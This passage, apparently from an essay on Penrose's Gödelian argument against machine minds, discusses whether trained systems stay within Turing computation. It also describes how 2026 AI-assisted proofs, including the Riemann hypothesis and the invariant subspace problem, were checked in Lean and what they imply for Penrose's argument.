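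Stern doesn't find this a convincing argument against machines. Oddly, KF proves some statements that are not true according to KF, including "$\lambda$ or not $\lambda$". The proof also assumes only that the reasoner accepts ordinary logic and proves nothing untrue, not that the reasoner is a machine, so it would rule out Penrose's non-computational mathematicians as well.

### What remains in dispute

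Most logicians in this debate reject the premise that the robots are justifiably certain that they are sound, along with the matching claim about people. They can do this without showing that human mathematics is unsound or that M is unknowable. Stern reports that Gödelian proofs against machines have not won general acceptance and that many people consider them unsound. Critics agree less about exactly what is wrong with the newest one. Chalmers thinks the mistake is assuming the certainty itself, Stern thinks the argument depends on a naive idea of truth, and Koellner finds particular steps that break the rules of his system. The logician Per Lindström, who wrote about the argument in 2001 and 2006, also found it inconclusive but thought it less clear exactly why.

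Gödel told Hao Wang that clearing up the paradoxes about notions that apply to themselves, such as proof, would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. The work in DTK counts against this expectation but does not refute it. Stern reports Koellner's concession that nobody can survey every possible theory of truth, so a better one might still support a convincing argument.

Penrose holds that there is an ideal standard of proof, independent of any particular mathematician, which people can approach by correcting their errors. Koellner and Stern accept the notion of what people can prove "in principle" for the sake of argument, but both doubt that it makes clear sense. If they are right, there is no definite answer to whether a machine could prove exactly what people can prove in principle. There would still be a definite answer to the narrower question of whether a particular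 machine can prove the theorems that mathematicians actually prove.

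## Whether these processes stay within present-day computation

Penrose's condition that engineers could build the robot within "present-day computer-driven ideas" combines a logical question with a practical one. The logical question is whether the building process is *Turing-computable*, meaning that an ordinary computer could carry it out given enough time and memory. The practical question is whether today's methods can build a system that does mathematics at the highest level. The answers can differ, as with a short program that could play perfect chess by examining every possible game but that no real computer could finish running.

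### Training and selection on a digital computer

Turing defined computation in 1936 using an imaginary machine with a finite table of instructions and an endless tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads one square, and the table determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters. *Turing Machines*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a machine with two states. It writes 0 in one state and 1 in the other, then moves right and changes state after each digit. If it starts on a blank tape, it writes 010101 and so on forever, so "this machine never halts" is a true P-sentence.

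A Turing machine can do anything a digital computer can, only more slowly, and this includes gradient training. A computer stores each weight in a few bytes, so the weight has finitely many possible values. A fixed program calculates the next set of weights from the current set and the next batch of data. If timing differences change the order of the additions, a program could still calculate the result. Genetic algorithms copy, cut and compare strings, which programs can also do. DiscoRL's second network and AlphaEvolve's language model are programs too.

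Penrose's construction of $Q(M)$ requires all of M to be computable. If some part of the building process were not computable, his contradiction would not follow, and that part would be a candidate for the noncomputable ingredient he attributes to human minds. Several such parts have been proposed.

### Coin tosses

Random numbers generated from a seed are computable, but engineers could use physical noise instead. An endless series of fair coin tosses is almost certainly one that no program could print, because people can number all possible programs but not all possible endless series. A machine with a coin can therefore easily produce non-computable output.

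However, it can't produce a non-computable output chosen in advance. *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, 1956) proved that if a machine with a fair coin has any chance above zero of listing a particular set of statements, an ordinary machine can list that set too.

The proof is simplest for a coin-tossing program that answers yes-or-no questions and has a better than even chance of getting each one right. An ordinary program can go through every possible series of one toss, then of two, then of three, and count how many lead to each answer. It prints an answer once more than half of the series of a given length lead to it, so it prints "yes" if five of the eight series of three tosses lead to "yes". The right answer eventually passes half and the wrong answer never does, so the printed answer is always right. Penrose's vote among all the possible robots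 relies on the same idea.

Some biased coins are an exception. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads, written in binary, has a 1 in the $n$th place exactly when the $n$th program halts. Someone could estimate these digits by tossing the coin repeatedly, though each further digit would take about four times as many tosses. But the coin's bias would already have to encode all the answers, and nobody knows how to make or recognise such a coin.

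### Input from outside

Simulated surroundings are part of M and add nothing beyond computation. If the robot learns in the physical world instead, whether the whole process is computable depends on the world.

Any finite record of the world is computable, because a program can contain it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, another of the nine critics, argued that some program could therefore produce everything a person ever says or writes, since all of it is finite. Penrose replied that astronomers' observations of the planets are finite too. A program could print those observations whether or not any theory of the planets was true, yet people still use them to choose between theories.

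Penrose also pointed out that a program with stored answers needs an answer for every question and follow-up question that anyone might ask. With a vocabulary the size of Instella's, there are about $10^{102}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Whoever writes the answers also has to work out which ones are correct, which takes the ability whose nature is in dispute.

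Penrose could make a similar point about language models, since people wrote much of the mathematics in their training data. If human understanding is non-computable, the data contains some of its results. But the data is finite, and after training the model has to compute its answers to new questions. The data can help the model a great deal, but it can't give the model an unlimited ability to answer questions that no program can answer. To have that ability, the model would have to keep consulting a non-computable source. If Penrose is right about people, a robot could do this by regularly asking mathematicians for help.

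### Weights with infinitely many digits

In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that networks which feed their outputs back into themselves can compute exactly what Turing machines can, if the weights are fractions. But if the weights can be any real numbers, with infinitely many digits, some of these networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can.

Their extra power comes from the digits of their weights. A single weight could record, in its $n$th binary digit, whether the $n$th program halts. The network reads the digits by repeatedly doubling the number and removing the whole part, which is the next digit. For example, 0.1011 in binary is 0.6875 in decimal. Doubling it gives 1.375, so the first digit is 1 and 0.375 remains. Doubling that gives 0.75, so the second digit is 0. The next two doublings give 1.5 and 1, so the last two digits are both 1. Siegelmann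 and Sontag used a slightly different code, but the principle is the same.

Noise ruins this method because every doubling also doubles the error. If the weight is wrong by one part in a million, the error is larger than the number itself after 20 doublings. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in the late 1990s that, with common kinds of noise, such networks can recognise only the patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can, which are fewer than a Turing machine can recognise. Real synapses also seem imprecise. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that synapses in one part of a rat's brain come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, or less than five bits of information each.

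Someone would also have to find the right weights. The logician Martin Davis objected that these networks produce non-computable output only because someone put non-computable information into them. Gradient training on a digital computer cannot supply that information.

### Answers that may change

In 1965, E. Mark Gold and the philosopher Hilary Putnam separately studied machines that may change their answers. Turing had proved that no program can take any other program and correctly decide whether it halts. A program that may revise its answer can do this, in a sense:

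1. Print "it never halts".
2. Run the other program one step at a time.
3. If it halts, change the answer to "it halts".

If the other program halts after 500 steps, the answer is wrong until then and right from then on. If it never halts, the answer is right from the start. So the answer changes at most once and always ends up right, but until it changes, someone watching can't tell whether it is final.

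For very small Turing machines that start on a blank tape, people know how long to wait before concluding that a machine will never halt. With two states and two symbols, any machine that halts does so within six steps. With five states and two symbols, the limit is 47,176,870 steps, as an online collaboration proved in 2024. No program can calculate the limit for every number of states, because such a program could solve the halting problem.

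A robot could put a star on every P-sentence and remove the star if the computation halts. Every step is ordinary computation, but the stars it never removes mark exactly the true P-sentences, which no formal system can list. A computable process can therefore approach a non-computable ideal.

Penrose considered a similar possibility, that mathematicians could be computational even if the ideal they strive for is not, and granted that it might "seem not unreasonable". He objected that they would then need some access to the ideal to approach it. But the robot with removable stars approaches the ideal without such access.

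But Penrose's own robots star only what they have established beyond doubt, whereas the revising robot stars everything before doing any work. Penrose says that mathematicians can normally tell whether an argument is correct if they have enough time and perseverance. In many cases the revising robot can never tell, so it is not a counterexample to his argument.

It does cause trouble for Penrose's claim that errors don't matter because people can correct them. If a star means that a sentence will survive all future correction, a computer may be unable to list the starred sentences, in which case he can't construct $Q(M)$. If it means only that the robots accept the sentence now, some of the starred sentences may be false.

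### A mind that changes its own rules

Turing's 1936 definition relied partly on the idea that a person calculating can be in only a finite number of states of mind. In a 1972 note, Gödel called this a philosophical error. He thought the mind keeps developing, so the number of its states could grow without limit even if it was finite at every moment. His example was set theory, where mathematicians keep finding stronger axioms about infinity. He conceded that nobody understood this process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure.

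As with Seager's changing algorithm, growth alone does not take a system beyond computation. The system goes beyond computation only if no program can generate the series of its later stages. Suppose the first day's machine contains a table with the correct answer to whether program 1 halts, the second day's table covers programs 1 and 2, and so on. Each machine is an ordinary computer with a finite table, but no program could produce the whole series, so something outside the system would have to supply each new answer.

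The philosophers Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir defend Turing against Gödel's criticism, arguing that Turing's definition concerned a person following fixed instructions, not everything a mind can do. On their reading, Turing thought of the mind as turning from one machine into another as it learns, which is much closer to Gödel's view than Gödel realised.

In a 1947 lecture in London, Turing described a machine that learns by modifying its own instructions, according to *¿Puede una inteligencia artificial reescribirse a sí misma?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The blog also covers a November 2026 paper by researchers at several American universities, who built a language model that improves by rewriting its own weights. The model is still a program that calculates new numbers and stores them, so Penrose could describe it with a single M.

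### Physics that no computer could simulate

In a lecture that Koellner quotes, Gödel described the brain as "to all appearances" a finite machine. He concluded that if the mind surpasses every machine, it can't be reduced to the workings of the brain. Penrose also thinks the mind surpasses every machine, but he still attributes it to the brain and expects physics to change to explain how.

In quantum theory, a particle can be in a *superposition*, a combination of several states at once. An equation describes how the combination changes over time, but a measurement finds only one of the states, and the theory gives only the probability of each. Penrose proposes that nature makes this choice by itself, without anyone measuring. If an object is in two places at once, its mass bends space-time in two ways at once, and he thinks such a combination is unstable. It lasts for roughly

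$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E}$$

where $\hbar$ is a constant of quantum theory and $E$ is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The greater the difference, the sooner the choice.

Penrose suggests that in the brain the combination would involve tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules. Once enough tubulin had moved, the combination would settle into one arrangement, which could change the strength of synapses on thousands of neurons at once. He expects the non-computability to lie mainly in which arrangement results rather than in when this happens.

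However, if nature chose at random, with probabilities that a computer could calculate, the 1956 theorem suggests that the brain could compute nothing more than a computer with a coin can. The physicist Lajos Diósi had proposed a very similar theory in 1989. Others amended it, and the amended version is entirely random. Penrose sees no essential conflict between the two sets of ideas, but he admits that his reasons for expecting a full theory to be non-computable are "far from conclusive". He has separate reasons from physics to want a new theory of how superpositions end, but his case that it must be non-computable rests mostly on the argument from Gödel's theorem.

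Experiments cannot test for non-computability directly. Penrose compares it to determinism, which nobody observes directly either. Physicists test a theory in other ways, and if it passes, they accept that the world is deterministic to the extent that the theory is. Penrose admits he is at a disadvantage because his theory has yet to be discovered. In 2020, Sandro Donadi and colleagues used a detector deep under an Italian mountain to look for the faint radiation that the simplest version of Diósi's theory predicts. They did not find it, which rules out that version but not every theory of this kind.

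A simulation of natural selection is a program, but selection in nature is computable only if the physics of the organisms and their surroundings is. Evolution on Thompson's chip used physical effects that the logic diagram left out. If cells contained a non-computable effect that helped animals survive, natural selection could have used it in the same way, and a computer simulation would leave it out. So if Penrose is right about physics, the selection that produced people is outside present-day computation, even though selection among simulated robots is within it. But nobody has found a biological process that requires such an effect.

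Penrose also asks why minds should be possible under any set of laws rather than only under ours. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules. Moravec had suggested that conscious beings could arise in it. People have shown how to build a universal computer inside the Game of Life, so with enough space and time it could run any of the training procedures described above. It could fail to produce a mathematician only if mathematicians need something that computation can't provide.

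### What trained systems proved in 2026

Penrose expected in 1996 that, in practice, a computer without genuine understanding would "eventually be found out" by sensitive enough questioning, at least in most cases. He did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could talk as easily and intelligently as MJC does in his dialogue. Language models now hold such conversations every day, and in 2026 they settled several famous mathematical problems.

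In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

In November came the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have a smooth formula that estimates how many primes there are below any number $x$. Below a trillion, there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the formula gives about 38,000 too many. The hypothesis implies that for all $x$ from 2,657 upwards, the error is less than

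$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

which is about 1.1 million when $x$ is a trillion. If the hypothesis were false, the error would exceed this limit somewhere, and a program that checked one value after another could find it. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore equivalent to a P-sentence, the kind of statement that Penrose's robots star.

In August, Anthropic reported that an earlier attempt by Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had produced a new result about the function it concerns. Claude wrote up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians did so, including Levent Alpöge, who had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis.

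Alpöge released a full proof on 20 November. In a note with it, he writes that he thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". For example, Claude suggested one of the most surprising steps and, in part of the subject, had a technical mastery that Alpöge lacked. He says that he is presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035.

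Alpöge's expertise clearly mattered, but comparing the two attempts doesn't show how much, because other things could also have changed between August and November.

People contributed less to the result that followed on 2 December, which concerns linear operators, rules that move the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every such rule keeps some line in place, although it may move points along it. This can fail in infinitely many dimensions. For example, the rule that turns the list $(x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots)$ into $(0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$ keeps no line in place. It does keep a larger part of the space in place, since every list that begins with 0 becomes another list that begins with 0.

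The *invariant subspace problem* is the question of whether every operator that never stretches anything by more than some fixed factor has a closed subspace that it maps into itself, other than the zero point or the whole space. For Hilbert space, the most important type of infinite-dimensional space, the question had been open for decades. An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

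### Checking proofs that nobody has read

Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. He also had a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which he decided not to post and which ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how people could be certain within a day that the proof was correct. Experts had already checked that the statement in Lean's mathematical library was the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several programs checked every step.

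These checks take little time. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then checked a version of about 76,000 lines that researchers at Anthropic had produced with Claude five days after the original, and it also passed. For the invariant subspace problem, Go Check Yourself ran three separate checkers and confirmed that the theorem was about Hilbert space. This mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples for some other infinite-dimensional spaces.

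Understanding the Riemann proof takes much longer. Rubinstein wrote a guide to it in the style of ordinary number theory, with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and still derives the central inequality from thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Like Hillis with his sorting networks, mathematicians were certain that the proof worked before anyone could fully explain how.

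### What the proofs mean for Penrose

These results count heavily against what Penrose expected in practice. The models can't have retrieved stored answers, because nobody had the answers. If Penrose maintains that the models lack understanding, then a system can evidently do mathematics of the highest importance without it, and questioning the system may not reveal that it's missing. Otherwise he has to accept that computation has produced some understanding.

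He could reply that the understanding came from people, who wrote the training data and, in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, guided the work. This reasonably explains part of Alpöge's proof, but it fits the invariant subspace problem less well, because there an internal model found the argument and people confirmed it. Human mathematicians also learn from other people's work, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand what they add.

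The proofs don't settle the argument from Gödel's theorem, because Lean is a formal system. A short program could list all its theorems, starting with those that have the shortest proofs, and it would eventually reach the Riemann hypothesis. No real computer could get that far, since there are $10^{2000}$ possible strings of just 1,000 characters drawn from 100 symbols. The models found the proof in a reasonable time, which Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out for a machine.

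The theorem does imply that if Lean's rules are consistent, nobody can prove in Lean that they are. The Lean and Mathlib communities describe two checkers that come with a proof that they never accept a false proof, but this guarantee is "relative to set theory", so anyone who relies on it must also trust set theory. Penrose would say that mathematicians trust set theory because they understand it. A language model can also write that set theory is consistent and give the usual reasons. A program that only prints those sentences could do the same, so the statement alone doesn't show whether the model has any insight.

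The way people checked these proofs also suggests how a computational mathematician could be reliable without fully trusting its own reasoning. Claude proposes arguments, some of which may be wrong, and Lean rejects the ones that fail. A robot that combined the two and starred only the P-sentences that Lean accepted would star only truths, as long as Lean's rules are sound. Like the simple robot that stars only what follows from the axioms of arithmetic, it would escape Penrose's contradiction because it draws no conclusions from its own soundness.

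Penrose set out to refute the assumption that mechanisms people can write down could produce such good mathematicians. The success of present methods makes that assumption more plausible than it was in 1996. If trained systems come to match mathematicians in every respect, his contradiction will have to come from some other premise, most likely the robots' certainty that their own reasoning is sound.
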